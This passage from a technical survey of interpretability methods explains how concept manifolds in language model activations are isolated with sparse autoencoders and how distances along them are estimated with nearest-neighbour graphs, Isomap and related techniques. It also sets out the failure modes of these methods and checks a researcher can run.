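Holmström and colleagues show that this last rule can fail, because the components with the most variance need not be the ones that encode the concept. At certain layers of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, two components hold 98% of the variance. They trained classifiers to identify which of the ten languages a text was in. The classifiers did no better than chance when given only those two components, but were right 96–99% of the time when given everything else. A researcher studying languages would have lost nearly all the relevant information by keeping only those two components.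 Their activations came from varied sentences, and the risk should be lower when the inputs differ only in the concept.

### Rebuilding activations from a sparse autoencoder

The methods so far rely on choosing inputs or axes for one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its directions from general text, before anyone has chosen a concept. It approximates each activation as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. To isolate years, a researcher picks the group of directions that respond to years and sets every other coefficient to zero.

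For the years in GPT-2, Modell and colleagues used the procedure of Engels and colleagues, which groups directions by cosine similarity and skips inputs for which no direction in the group has a coefficient above zero. Modell and colleagues applied no further projection before measuring distances, because the rebuilt activations were already low-dimensional.

Keeping only the chosen group of SAE directions removes the contributions of all other directions in the dictionary. It also removes any part of the concept that the SAE failed to learn or that the researcher left out of the group. How serious this loss is depends on how the SAE divides a curved shape among straight directions.

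### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues start from the assumption that each activation is a sum of points, one from the manifold of each concept present. They call this an additive mixture of manifolds, and it is closely related to the multidimensional hypothesis. A manifold may only fit in a flat space with more dimensions than its own. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but needs a two-dimensional plane.

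In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small group of directions spans the flat space containing a manifold, and the SAE uses this same group for every point on the manifold. For a circle, two directions would be enough, and their coefficients would change smoothly around it. They prove that capture follows if the dictionary contains such a group, the reconstruction error is small, and no two dictionary directions are too similar. For a manifold in a k-dimensional space, the proof requires the cosine similarity between any two directions to be below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a helix. The proof also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the coefficients. A real SAE computes them in one quick step and may choose worse ones.

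An SAE can instead tile the manifold, using different directions for different parts. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, each direction covers one stretch of the manifold and switches off where the next direction's stretch begins. In dilution, several directions are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. Dilution resembles capture in that directions work together, and shattering in that no small group covers the whole shape.

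Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that training can reward tiling. When they trained SAEs on points from a plain circle, the SAEs slightly reduced their training loss by covering the circle with more directions, each active less often.

### A test with known manifolds

To see when capture occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial 128-dimensional activations from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with six versions of each. They rescaled all 48 shapes to the same overall size and placed each in its own randomly oriented subspace. Each activation was the sum of points from four of these shapes, plus tiny noise. They trained SAEs with 512 directions, allowing between 3 and 25 directions to be active at once.

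Each shape's score was the share of its known contribution that could be rebuilt from the few SAE directions that best explained it. Scores were best when about four directions could be active. With fewer, the SAE split the shapes across unrelated groups, and with many more, it spread them across redundant directions.

The optimum of four active directions is surprisingly low. Each shape occupies about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing all four shapes in an activation would take about ten active directions. An SAE limited to four cannot do this for most inputs, so even the best score in the test falls short of full capture. The analysis of which directions are active together also gave its clearest groups at higher limits, of about 8 to 16. The test was also easy because the 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total and could almost exactly fill the space without overlapping, whereas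 a language model has to fit in far more concepts.

### What SAEs do in a real model

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five types on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 directions. They mainly analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in activations. They tested the SAEs on concepts including colours, temperatures, ages, days and years.

Adding directions kept improving the reconstruction of a concept well beyond the number of dimensions its manifold occupies. The paper concludes that current SAEs dilute manifolds. But for concepts such as sentence length, the inputs were ordinary texts that differ in many other ways, and some of the extra directions may have been needed to capture those differences.

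In one comparison of different SAEs, the individual directions matched poorly, but the coefficients for points on the same manifold aligned closely. The manifold's shape therefore appears to be more stable than the directions used to describe it, which is encouraging for measuring distances.

### Grouping directions that are active together

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many directions, a researcher has to find them all. Cosine similarity may be a poor guide for this, because under capture the directions in a group can be at right angles, and under tiling the directions for different parts of a curve can differ considerably.

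Bhalla and colleagues therefore group directions by when they are active. They record each direction as on (+1) or off (−1) for every input, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i), where the first sum runs over pairs i < j.

Here s_i is the state of direction i, and h_i accounts for how often it is on. The coupling J_ij measures how strongly directions i and j depend on each other once the model has accounted for all the other directions. It is positive if they tend to be on together, as in capture, and negative if they exclude each other, as in shattering. Dilution produces couplings of both signs. An algorithm then looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign.

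Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four other measures on nine directions, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one direction is on given that another is, separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity did not separate them. The test was small, and the researchers had used labelled data to choose the directions. When they applied the Ising method to a whole dictionary without labels, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and also found one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still describe such grouping as a workaround, because directions that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

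### Distances measured on SAE output

Shattering can badly distort distances between rebuilt activations. If only one direction is active for 1914, 1915 and 1916, the three rebuilt activations lie on a single ray from the origin. Scaling them to length one makes them the same point, so the distance between them is zero. All the distance in that part of the century comes from the jump to the next direction. Dilution gives a smoother curve, but its distances still depend on which directions are in the group. For example, including directions for the last digit moves 1914 closer to 1924, and leaving them out removes a difference between 1914 and 1915.

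The coefficients are even less suitable. Under complete shattering, two years with different active directions share no active coefficients. If every active coefficient is 1, any two such years are √2 apart, whether a decade or a century separates them.

This matters for the years in GPT-2, where Modell and colleagues found larger gaps between recent years. An SAE that rebuilds early years from only a few directions would produce a similar pattern by placing those years too close together. To rule this out, one could measure the spacing again without the SAE's coefficients. One way, which Bhalla and colleagues tried for days and colours, is to project the original activations onto the flat space spanned by a group of directions. This reproduced the shapes more faithfully than either the rebuilt activations or the coefficients. The projection still depends on the choice of group, but not on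 which directions are active for each input.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel et al., 2026) introduced a newer design, block-sparse featurizers, and tested it on vision models. These featurizers divide the dictionary into small blocks of directions from the start, to avoid having to find groups afterwards. One version, described in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), selects a few blocks by the overall size of their coefficients and uses every direction within them, so a whole colour circle can switch on as one unit. The directions in each block are at right angles to each other and have length one, so distances between coefficients equal distances between the rebuilt activations. But *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that giving a block enough room for a concept does not ensure that training gathers the concept there.

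## How is distance along the manifold computed from a nearest-neighbour graph?

After isolating a concept, a researcher has a set of vectors, such as one for each of the 365 dates, but doesn't know the curve or surface they lie on. Researchers usually estimate geodesic distance, the shortest distance along that curve or surface, by joining each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the edge lengths along the shortest route through the resulting graph. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) built Isomap on this method in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*. Researchers who study language models usually skip Isomap's last step, which embeds the points in a low-dimensional Euclidean space, and compare the graph distances directly with a reference.

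### The algorithm

1. Start with n vectors that represent values of the concept.
2. Compute the distance between every pair. This can be the Euclidean distance or the angle between the two vectors, which is the arccosine of their cosine similarity.
3. For each point, list the k nearest other points.
4. Join two points with an edge if either is on the other's list. A stricter version requires each to be on the other's list.
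5. Check that the graph is connected, meaning that some path of edges leads from any point to any other. If it isn't, raise k by one and return to step 3.
6. Give each edge a length equal to the distance from step 2.
7. From every point, run Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path to each of the others.
8. Return an n by n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the length of the shortest path from i to j.

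In pseudocode:

```
for every pair i, j:
    d[i,j] = distance(x[i], x[j])

k = 0
repeat:
    k = k + 1
    G = graph with n points and no edges
    for every i:
        for every j among the k points nearest to i:
            add edge i-j of length d[i,j] to G
until G is connected

for every i:
    D[i, all] = dijkstra(G, start = i)
return D
```

The algorithm never uses the reference distance. The connectivity rule in step 5 also fixes k without using the calendar. Choosing k to best match the calendar would cause the same problem as choosing the number of components that way.

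### Why short steps can be trusted

If a stretch of curve has length s and bends like a circle of radius r, the straight-line distance between its ends is approximately s(1 − s²/24r²), so halving s cuts the relative error to about a quarter. On the example curve from the theory, (cos t, sin t, cos 3t, sin 3t)/√2, a straight step is too short by 9.0% for points 30 degrees apart, by 2.3% for points 15 degrees apart, and by 0.01% for points one day apart. Adding steps together doesn't increase the relative error, so a path made of steps that are each 2.3% too short is also 2.3% too short in total.

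A long straight-line distance may be a poor estimate of distance along the curve, and we can't tell from its length alone. Two points on this curve that are 1.22 apart in a straight line may be 36 degrees apart, with 1.40 of curve between them, or 120 degrees apart, with 4.68 between them. The graph method keeps only the straight-line distances between nearest neighbours, and assumes that these points are also neighbours along the curve.

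### Which points to join

One point can be among another's k nearest neighbours without the reverse being true. For example, a point on the edge of a cluster may have its nearest neighbours inside the cluster, while those neighbours all have k closer ones. *Laplacian Matrix for Dimensionality Reduction and Clustering* (2019) describes two ways of making the graph symmetric. The first connects two points if either is among the other's k nearest, so every point has at least k neighbours. The second connects them only if each is among the other's k nearest, so every point has at most k.

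In an example from *Persistent Homology of Time Series through Complex Networks* (2026), five points each list their two nearest neighbours, and the "either" rule produces a connected graph with six edges. Recomputing the example with the "both" rule leaves four edges, which form a triangle and a separate pair. No path connects the two groups, so the distance between them is infinite. The "both" rule therefore needs a larger k to connect the same points, but it is less likely to join an isolated point to a remote part of the manifold.

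Another option is to join all pairs of points closer than a fixed radius ε. This works well when the points are evenly spaced. In GPT-2, however, the gaps between recent years are wider than those between early ones, so a radius large enough to join 1998 to 1999 would also join many early years to one another. A k-NN graph adapts to the local spacing. Tenenbaum and colleagues found k typically easier to set than ε for this reason, but they warn that k can give misleading results when the number of dimensions varies across the data. They expected such variation in a set of handwritten digits, so they used a fixed radius there. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) recommends the k-NN graph as a first choice for clustering, where uneven spacing is also a problem.

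Mathematicians often prefer the fixed radius because it simplifies proofs. *EmbedOR* (2025), a method for visualising clusters, has proofs for fixed-radius graphs and experiments on k-NN graphs.

Outliers also affect the two graphs differently. With a fixed radius, a point far from all others has no edges, so its graph distance to every other point is infinite, which makes it easy to find and remove. A k-NN graph with the "either" rule always gives such a point at least k edges, however long they are. Whiteley and colleagues recommend the smallest ε or k that connects the graph, but for data with outliers they suggest setting ε to a fixed quantile of the distances, such as 5%, and dropping any points outside the largest connected part.

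### The smallest k that connects the graph

Modell and colleagues use the smallest k that connects the graph, which was 10 when they ordered the years in GPT-2. It was 27 for more than 2,400 species of bacteria in *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire. This rule keeps edges short, which brings the measured length of a curve closer to its true length. On a surface, a small k can also make paths too long, because they have to zigzag. If points form a square grid and each is joined to its four nearest neighbours, a diagonal path through the graph is 41% longer than the straight line.

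The smallest k that connects the graph also gives a clue to how the points are arranged. Under the "either" rule, every separate piece of the graph contains at least k + 1 points. If the smallest connecting k is 27, then at k = 26 some group of at least 27 species had no edge to any other species, and each member's 26 nearest neighbours were all in that group. A high connecting k therefore suggests tight clusters, and all paths between them may depend on a few edges.

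A connected graph can still have the wrong shape. Suppose twelve evenly spaced months form a ring, but the graph is missing the edge between December and January. The only path between those two months then runs through the other ten, so their graph distance is eleven months instead of one. The correlation between graph distance and circular month distance falls from 1.00 to 0.53. If a concept should form a loop, it makes sense to check that the graph forms a closed loop too.

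Tenenbaum and colleagues mention that extra information, such as the order in which observations were made, can help to determine neighbours. That is reasonable when the order is not in question. But if a researcher joined each year to the next and then reported that the graph put the years in order, the result would follow from how they built the graph.

### How long is an edge?

For vectors of length one, Euclidean and angular distance pick the same neighbours, because the Euclidean distance between two such vectors at angle θ is 2 sin(θ/2), which increases as θ goes from 0 to π. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) uses this fact to build a graph of droplet shapes from Euclidean distances without computing the angles.

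Straight-line and angular distance then give the same edges but different edge lengths. Points 30 degrees apart on the worked curve are 1.065 apart in a straight line and 1.123 apart by angle, while the true length of curve between them is 1.171. Angular distance is closer because the whole curve lies on a sphere, and the angle measures the shortest route over the sphere's surface, while the straight line cuts through its interior. The two distances are nearly equal for very short edges, differing by 0.04% at an angle of 0.1 radians.

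The choice of distance matters more when vectors differ in length, because angular distance ignores length and can select different neighbours. Goodfire used angular distance for averages of Evo 2's activations, which need not have length one. Projecting length-one embeddings onto a few principal components also changes their lengths.

The simplest alternative is to count edges, giving each a length of 1, but this hides uneven spacing. If each year is joined only to the year before and the year after, all consecutive years are one step apart, even where the model has placed them further apart. *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* analyses how the choice of edge length determines which distance the shortest-path lengths approach as the number of points grows.

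Clustering software often weights edges by similarity instead of distance, so a larger weight means that two points are closer. A shortest-path algorithm given such weights would treat the most similar neighbours as the furthest apart.

### Finding the shortest paths

Dijkstra's algorithm gives the starting point a distance of zero and every other point a provisional distance of infinity. It then repeatedly takes the unfinished point with the smallest provisional distance, makes that distance final, and checks whether going through this point shortens the route to any of its neighbours. The distance can be final because edges never have negative length, so a route through a more distant point could not be shorter.

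The original Isomap paper uses Floyd's algorithm, which finds all the distances together. It starts with a matrix D that contains the edge lengths, and infinity for pairs without an edge. For each point m in turn, it replaces every entry D(i, j) with the smaller of D(i, j) and D(i, m) + D(m, j). This takes about n³ steps. Running Dijkstra's algorithm from every point takes roughly n²k log n steps, since it examines only existing edges. For 2,400 species and k = 27, Dijkstra's algorithm takes about 1.7 billion steps and Floyd's takes 13.8 billion.

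Computing the pairwise distances takes about n²/2 comparisons, each over all coordinates. The 365 dates have 66,430 pairs, so with 3,072 coordinates per embedding this is about 200 million multiplications, which a laptop can do quickly. Time and memory become a concern for much larger sets. Whiteley and colleagues' experiments on about 10,000 airports took a few hours on a desktop computer, and the distance matrix for that many points has 100 million entries.

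### Twelve months on a bent loop

We can see how the choice of k affects the result by placing twelve points at 30-degree intervals on the worked curve, one for each month. The straight-line distance between adjacent months is 1.065. Each month's next nearest neighbours are the months four before and four after it, at 1.225. Months two apart are further from each other, at 1.581, because the curve bends back on itself.

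With k = 2, each month connects to the months before and after it, and the graph is a ring. With k = 4, each month also connects to the months four before and four after it, so a path from January to May takes a single step. With k = 3, two months tie for third-nearest neighbour, and the graph depends on which one the program picks.

| Months apart | Straight line | Graph, k = 2 | Graph, k = 4 | Along the curve |
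|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.065 | 1.065 | 1.065 | 1.171 |
| 2 | 1.581 | 2.130 | 2.130 | 2.342 |
| 3 | 1.414 | 3.195 | 2.290 | 3.512 |
| 4 | 1.225 | 4.260 | 1.225 | 4.683 |
| 5 | 1.693 | 5.324 | 2.290 | 5.854 |
| 6 | 2.000 | 6.389 | 3.355 | 7.025 |
| Correlation with months apart | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The correlations are over all 66 pairs of months. With k = 2, the graph distances are exactly proportional to the number of months between each pair, although each is about 9% shorter than the true distance along the curve. This shortfall doesn't affect the correlation because it is the same percentage for every pair.

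With k = 4, the correlation drops to 0.61, which is lower than for straight-line distance. The new edges are short circuits, which join points that are far apart along the curve. They also shorten the distance between pairs they don't join directly. For example, the shortest path from January to April now goes to May and then back to April, so its length falls from 3.195 to 2.290.

With only twelve points, it is easy to choose too large a k, because each month's third- and fourth-nearest points are already on the wrong part of the curve and only 15% further away than its true neighbours. If we place 365 dates on the same curve, each date's 70 nearest points are the 35 days before it and the 35 after, so any k up to 70 avoids short circuits.

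### From distances to a map

Isomap's first two steps build the graph and compute the matrix of shortest-path distances, as above. Its third step, classical multidimensional scaling, places points in a flat space so that the straight-line distances between them approximate those in the matrix.

Let D be the n by n matrix of graph distances, and let S contain the squares of its entries. Let H be the centring matrix, which has 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Classical scaling computes

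B = −½ H S H.

If the distances in D came from actual points in a flat space, B would contain the inner products of those points' positions, measured from their mean. We can recover positions from inner products with an eigendecomposition, which writes B in terms of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a number called an eigenvalue, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, in decreasing order. The coordinate of point i on axis p is then

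y_p(i) = √λ_p · v_p(i).

Keeping only the first two or three axes makes it possible to plot the data. Tenenbaum and colleagues tested the method on 698 images of a face, each with 4,096 pixels, using k = 6. The three axes it found correlated with the left-right pose (0.99), the up-down pose (0.90) and the direction of the light (0.92), respectively.

Some sets of graph distances, such as those around the ring of months, can't be reproduced exactly in a flat space of any dimension. April is 3.195 from both January and July, which are 6.389 apart, so it would have to lie halfway along the straight line between them. October would have to lie there too, but it is 6.389 from April. In such cases B has negative eigenvalues, and classical scaling replaces them with zero.

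Classical scaling places the months of the ring on a circle of radius 2.91. Neighbouring months are 1.51 apart on this map and opposite months are 5.82 apart, compared with graph distances of 1.065 and 6.389. The order is right, but distances on the map are not proportional to the number of months between points. Trosset and Büyükbaş (2020) point out in *Rehabilitating Isomap* that classical scaling finds the best match to the inner products in B, not to the distances. A test of isometry should therefore use the matrix of graph distances, with the map as an illustration.

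### Fitting a curve instead

A researcher can also avoid the graph by fitting a smooth curve or surface through the points and measuring along it. Wurgaft and colleagues do this with concept averages. To find the distance between two averages, they take the path between them in the fitted shape's coordinates and divide it into 150 equal intervals. They then map each division point back to activation space and add up the straight-line distances between successive points.

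A fitted curve allows much shorter steps than a graph with few points. On the worked curve, 150 steps between neighbouring months would almost eliminate the 9% shortfall, provided the fitted curve followed the true one. There is also no k to choose, and no edge can jump across a bend. But the researcher has to decide in advance how the points are arranged along the shape, for example that February lies between January and March. A k-NN graph can show that the model has arranged them differently.

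## When does the graph give the wrong distance?

Graph distance is too short when an edge connects points that are far apart along the manifold, and too long when the path zigzags between scattered points.

### The conditions for an accurate distance

Bernstein, de Silva, Langford and Tenenbaum proved in 2000 that graph distance approaches geodesic distance as points cover a manifold more densely. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic (2017), in *Unconstrained and Curvature-Constrained Shortest-Path Distances and their Approximation*, proved the result again for a wider class of shapes. They join all points closer than a radius ε. The possible error then depends on three properties of the data:

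- The gap η is the distance from the worst-covered place on the manifold to the nearest data point.
- The bend radius R is the radius of the tightest bend in any shortest path on the manifold.
- The branch separation is the straight-line distance below which two points must also be close along the manifold.

If ε is at least 4η, then

graph distance ≤ (1 + 4η/ε) × geodesic distance.

If ε is smaller than the branch separation and at most R/3, then

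geodesic distance ≤ (1 + 0.2(ε/R)²) × graph distance.

The first bound limits zigzags and requires edges that are long compared with the gaps between points. The second limits shortcuts and requires edges that are short compared with the bends in the manifold. A radius that satisfies both conditions exists only if the points are dense enough.

On the worked curve from the theory, R is 0.78 and the branch separation is 1.21. With 365 evenly spaced dates, η is 0.019. At ε = 0.26, the bounds guarantee that graph distances are at most 2% too short and at most 30% too long. The real error is much smaller because paths through points on a single curve can't zigzag. Graph distances between distant dates are about 0.4% too short. Paths on a surface can zigzag, and dense coverage also takes more points. Halving the gap between points takes about twice as many points on a curve but four times as many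 on a surface.

Tenenbaum and colleagues give a version of the guarantee for k-NN graphs with evenly spread points. It sets k to roughly half the number of points expected within a distance of ε/2, so k has to grow with the sample. Modell and colleagues instead use the smallest k that connects the graph, which may be far from this value, so the guarantee doesn't cover their rule. The guarantee also assumes that every point lies exactly on the manifold.

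### Noise creates short circuits

Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, showed that Isomap can fail when points lie slightly off the manifold. They added a little random noise to each coordinate of the test data from the original Isomap paper, 1,000 points on a rolled-up sheet called a Swiss roll. A neighborhood radius of 5 had unrolled the clean sheet, but with the noise it gave a badly folded map because some edges connected one layer of the roll to the next.

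They warned that even one such edge can change many distances. For example, if 100 points are spaced evenly along the worked curve and each is joined to the next, adding one false edge between two points 115 degrees apart shortens 1,180 of the 4,950 pairwise distances, or 24%.

A reply published with the comment showed that Isomap gave a correct map of the same noisy data at radii from 4.3 to 4.6. The noise had a standard deviation of 7.5% of the separation between layers. A suitable radius could be found for noise up to about 12% with 1,000 points, and up to about 20% with 2,000. If noise moves each point by at most c, the largest safe radius shrinks by 2c, because the two ends of an edge can each move c towards the other. The reply left open what to do when the noise is so high that no radius avoids short circuits.

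Balasubramanian and Schwartz also objected that choosing the right radius requires knowing the manifold's shape in advance. The reply proposes choosing the radius from the data, by looking for radii that keep almost all points connected and let a flat map closely reproduce the graph distances. The usable radii ranged from 3.5 to 6.2 for the clean roll and from 3.5 to 4.6 for the noisy one.

Even for a perfect ring of twelve months, a two-dimensional map leaves about 5% of the variance in the graph distances unexplained. When applying this test to concepts that form loops, a researcher should therefore look for a sudden rise in the unexplained variance as the radius grows, but not expect it to start near zero.

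### Noise also lengthens paths

Noise makes short steps too long because it adds sideways movement to each one. Suppose the 365 dates on the worked curve have noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of three coordinates. The noise then lengthens a path that stops at every date by about 13% on average, but a path that stops at every sixth date by only about 0.4%.

A small k forces paths to take many short steps, which helps prevent short circuits but increases this second error. If the noise and spacing are the same everywhere, all long distances grow by about the same percentage and their correlation with the reference barely changes. If they vary, noise inflates distances most where points are close together.

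### Removing false edges

Modell and colleagues warn that short circuits can cause "enormous errors" in the estimated distances, and that researchers often have to prune the graph by hand to get reasonable estimates. Researchers who flatten maps of the brain's folded surface had long checked connections by hand similarly, so that nearly touching points on opposite sides of a fold did not count as neighbours.

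A graph of the brain's surface can be checked against an independent picture of that surface, but there is usually no such picture for activations. Deleting an edge because it joins January to May would build the calendar into distances that are meant to be compared with it, so a pruning rule should use only the activations.

*Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg, 2024) gives one such rule. Ollivier-Ricci curvature measures how close the neighbours of one end of an edge are to the neighbours of the other end. The calculation is like spreading sand evenly over the first end's other neighbours, then moving it along the graph's edges until it is spread evenly over the second end's other neighbours, using the shortest total distance. In the version Saidi and colleagues use, the curvature is 1 minus the average number of edges a grain crosses.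 If both ends have the same other neighbours, no sand moves and the curvature is 1. If the edge is the only link between two regions, each grain crosses three edges and the curvature is −2.

Their algorithm removes all edges with strongly negative curvature, then looks for another route between the ends of each one. If that route is long compared with ε, the edge stays deleted. Otherwise, the algorithm puts it back. This check is necessary because some correct edges also have strongly negative curvature. Saidi and colleagues prove that, as noise vanishes, the curvature of every short circuit is −1 or below with probability approaching 1.

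The method works best when each point has many neighbours, which language-model concepts often lack. In a ring where each point is joined only to the next and the previous one, every edge has curvature −2 and no short alternative route, so the algorithm would delete the whole ring. The algorithm can also miss short circuits that form a regular pattern. In the twelve-month graph with k = 4, the false edges have curvature 1/3 and the correct ones −1/3, so the correct edges look more like short circuits than the false ones do.

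### Uneven sampling

A k-NN graph has short edges where points are dense and long edges where they are sparse. If a researcher counts edges instead of adding up their lengths, the shortest path therefore favours sparse regions, where each edge covers more ground. Morteza Alamgir and Ulrike von Luxburg analysed this effect in *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*. They proved that, after rescaling, the number of edges on the shortest path converges to the smallest possible value of

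∫ p^(1/d) ds

over all paths between the two points. Here p is the density of points along the path, d is the dimension, and ds is a small step. The result requires k to grow slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of points.

One simulation ran Isomap on 2,000 points spread over two dense squares and the sparse area around them, with k = 10 and distance measured by counting edges. The map stretched the squares and compressed their surroundings. The distortion should be small when the density is nearly uniform, or when the dimension d is high, because the exponent 1/d then evens out differences in density.

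The effect is strongest on a curve, where d = 1 and the integral is the share of data points between the two ends. With one activation per year, edge counts would match the calendar almost perfectly however unevenly the activations were spaced, so a researcher could report an isometry that doesn't exist.

Alamgir and von Luxburg show that when graph distance is the sum of straight-line edge lengths, it converges to ordinary length as the number of points grows, regardless of their density. With a limited number of points, uneven spacing still has some effect. Longer edges in sparse regions cut more off each bend, and noise inflates the short steps in dense regions. In GPT-2, recent years are further apart than early ones, and both errors make this stretching look smaller than it is. Short circuits among the closely packed early years would make it look larger.

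### An outlying group can spoil the whole graph

Under the smallest-k rule, the most isolated group in the data determines k for every point. If we place 100 points evenly on the worked curve, any k up to 18 is safe because each point's 18 nearest neighbours are the nine on either side of it. If we then add a tight cluster of 20 points far from the curve, the graph stays in two pieces until k reaches 20. At k = 20, every point on the curve gains edges to the points 115 degrees away, and the graph distance to those points falls from about 4.5 to 1.2.

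So the cluster creates short circuits in a part of the data that contains none of its points. The same risk arises in Evo 2, the DNA model, where one outlying order of bacteria affects the choice of k.

One remedy is to choose k for the main group alone and add only the shortest edge needed to attach each separate piece. The distances between pieces then depend on a few edges that cross empty space, so it makes sense to report those distances separately. The researcher can leave out a piece that doesn't belong to the concept, but should decide this without looking at how well the distances match the reference.

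### Hubs

In high-dimensional data, some points become nearest neighbours of a very large number of others, a problem known as hubness. If we measure positions from the mean of the data, the squared distance between two points x and y is

‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y.

The squared distance between points x and y is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y. When most of the variation is noise spread over many dimensions, x·y is small for most pairs compared with the other two terms. A point with an unusually small ‖x‖ is then closer than average to almost every other point, even if their concept values are unrelated.

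A hub acts as a shared shortcut between the points connected to it. In an extreme case, a point sits at the centre of the worked curve, exactly 1 away from every point on it. With only twelve months on the curve, neighbouring months are more than 1 apart, so all twelve would connect to the centre. No graph distance between months could then exceed 2, although the true distance along the curve between opposite months is 7.02. Averages of unrelated inputs, or activations in which the concept is barely present, could end up near the centre.

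Hubs are easy to detect by counting how many neighbour lists each point appears on. Each of the n points lists k neighbours, so the average count is exactly k, and a point with many times that count is a hub. The stricter "both" rule limits a hub to k edges. Projecting onto a few components also helps because it removes most of the noise dimensions, but it has the drawbacks described earlier.

### Too few values

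Twelve months on the worked curve are too sparse for the guarantee to apply at any radius. The gap η is 0.57, so the first bound requires a radius of at least 2.29, but no two points on the curve are more than 2 apart. Seven weekdays would leave even larger gaps. For concepts with so few values, a graph distance is the sum of a few edges that cross space with no data.

Collecting more activations per weekday doesn't fill these gaps if the activations form seven separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found in web text. It can also raise the k needed to connect the graph. With 100 activations in each of seven tight clusters, k must be at least 100, because each activation's 99 nearest neighbors are in its own cluster.

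In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that include weekday and month arithmetic. For each task, they used activations for a few hundred facts, each phrased in about 21 ways. They describe such data as "finite and clustered" and claim only that a smooth approximation can be useful, not that a true smooth manifold exists. For weekdays, it is safer to report which days are nearest to each other and how long each of the seven steps between consecutive days is than to call sums of those steps distances along a manifold.

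### Distances that avoid empty space

Fermat distances penalize long edges by raising each edge length to a power a greater than 1 before adding them up. Some versions then take the a-th root of the total. The name comes from Fermat's principle in optics, under which light takes the quickest route rather than the shortest.

With a = 2, doubling an edge's length quadruples its weight, so the path with the lowest total weight takes many short steps through dense regions. On the worked curve of 365 dates, a false edge between two dates 116 days apart has length 1.21, while the 116 daily steps between them add up to 4.46. The shortest path by ordinary graph distance therefore uses the false edge. After squaring, the false edge has weight 1.46 and the daily steps have a total weight of only 0.17, so the path stays on the curve.

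However, Fermat distance doesn't measure length. If a model places recent years twice as far apart as early ones, Fermat distance with a = 2 makes the recent gaps four times as large as the early ones. It also changes if the researcher samples the same curve more densely. A poor match with the calendar could therefore come from the sampling, and a good match doesn't establish isometry up to scale.

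Davis and Sethuraman (2017), in *Approximating Geodesics via Random Points*, studied a broad class of path costs, including ones that depend on density. For random points in a convex region, they proved that the lowest cost through a fixed-radius graph converges to the lowest cost of any continuous path, and that the lowest-cost paths converge too. Under their conditions, a researcher can choose how density affects distance and still get a well-defined limit. Alamgir and von Luxburg could not prove a limit for k-NN graphs when a is greater than 1.

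PHATE replaces the shortest path with many random walks. As Oozeer and colleagues describe it, the method builds a k-NN graph and runs a diffusion on it, which we can picture as random walks of t steps from each point. Each starting point then has a probability of reaching each other point, and the PHATE distance between two starting points compares the logarithms of these probabilities. A single false edge affects this distance less than it affects a shortest path, because most walks never take that edge. But a hub or many false edges still redirect many walks. PHATE distances also depend on t and on the density of points, and they need not be proportional to length along the manifold.

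PHATE and Fermat distances are most useful for comparison with the k-NN graph distance. If two values are close in the k-NN graph but far apart under both of the other distances, a short circuit is a likely cause.

### Checks a researcher can run

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis for a range of k. As k rises and edges get longer, distances should fall only slowly. For 100 points on the worked curve, the distance between opposite points is 7.02 at k = 2, 6.79 at k = 10 and 6.34 at k = 18. At k = 20 it drops to 3.47, which reveals the short circuits. If the smallest k that connects the graph is already beyond such a drop, the range has to include smaller values, where each connected piece is analysed separately.

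Deleting one edge at a time and recomputing all the distances shows how much the result depends on each edge. For 100 points and k = 10, there are at most 1,000 edges, so this takes little compute. If deleting an edge changes the distances a lot, many paths rely on it. That edge could be a short circuit or the only correct link across a gap, and edge lengths don't always distinguish the two. An edge that carries a large share of all paths is worth reporting in either case.

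Listing the longest edges and the values they join also helps. This catches outliers, but Saidi and colleagues warn that short circuits are not always longer than correct edges. A researcher who uses the list to remove an edge because of the values it joins should report the match with and without that edge.

Resampling tests whether the distances depend on particular inputs. For concept averages, one can split the inputs for each value into random halves, recompute the averages, and compare the two sets of graph distances. One can also leave out a random tenth of the concept values and rebuild the graph. The usual bootstrap, which draws points with replacement, works badly because copies of a point are at distance zero from each other and take up places on its list of neighbours.

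None of these checks shows how large an error to expect when the graph looks stable. A researcher can estimate that error by simulating a curve or surface whose true distances are known, with the same number of points and dimensions as the real data and similar spacing and bends. The noise should match the spread of real activations that share a concept value, including any directions in which that spread is larger. If each real data point is an average over m independent inputs, the researcher should divide the noise variance by m. The researcher then applies the same scaling, projection and rule for k as for the real activations, and repeats the simulation many times.

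Simulating a curve that is isometric to the calendar shows how high a correlation the method produces when the claim of isometry is true. Repeating the simulation with unevenly spaced dates shows whether the method can detect when the claim is false.

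## With what are the distances compared, and by which statistics?

The graph method gives a matrix of distances along the manifold between each pair of concept values. To test a claim about the concept, we need a matrix of reference distances for the same pairs and a statistic that compares the two matrices. Some common statistics reach their maximum even when the two sets of distances are far from proportional. The usual p-value formulas also assume that the pairs are independent, but the distances in a matrix never are.

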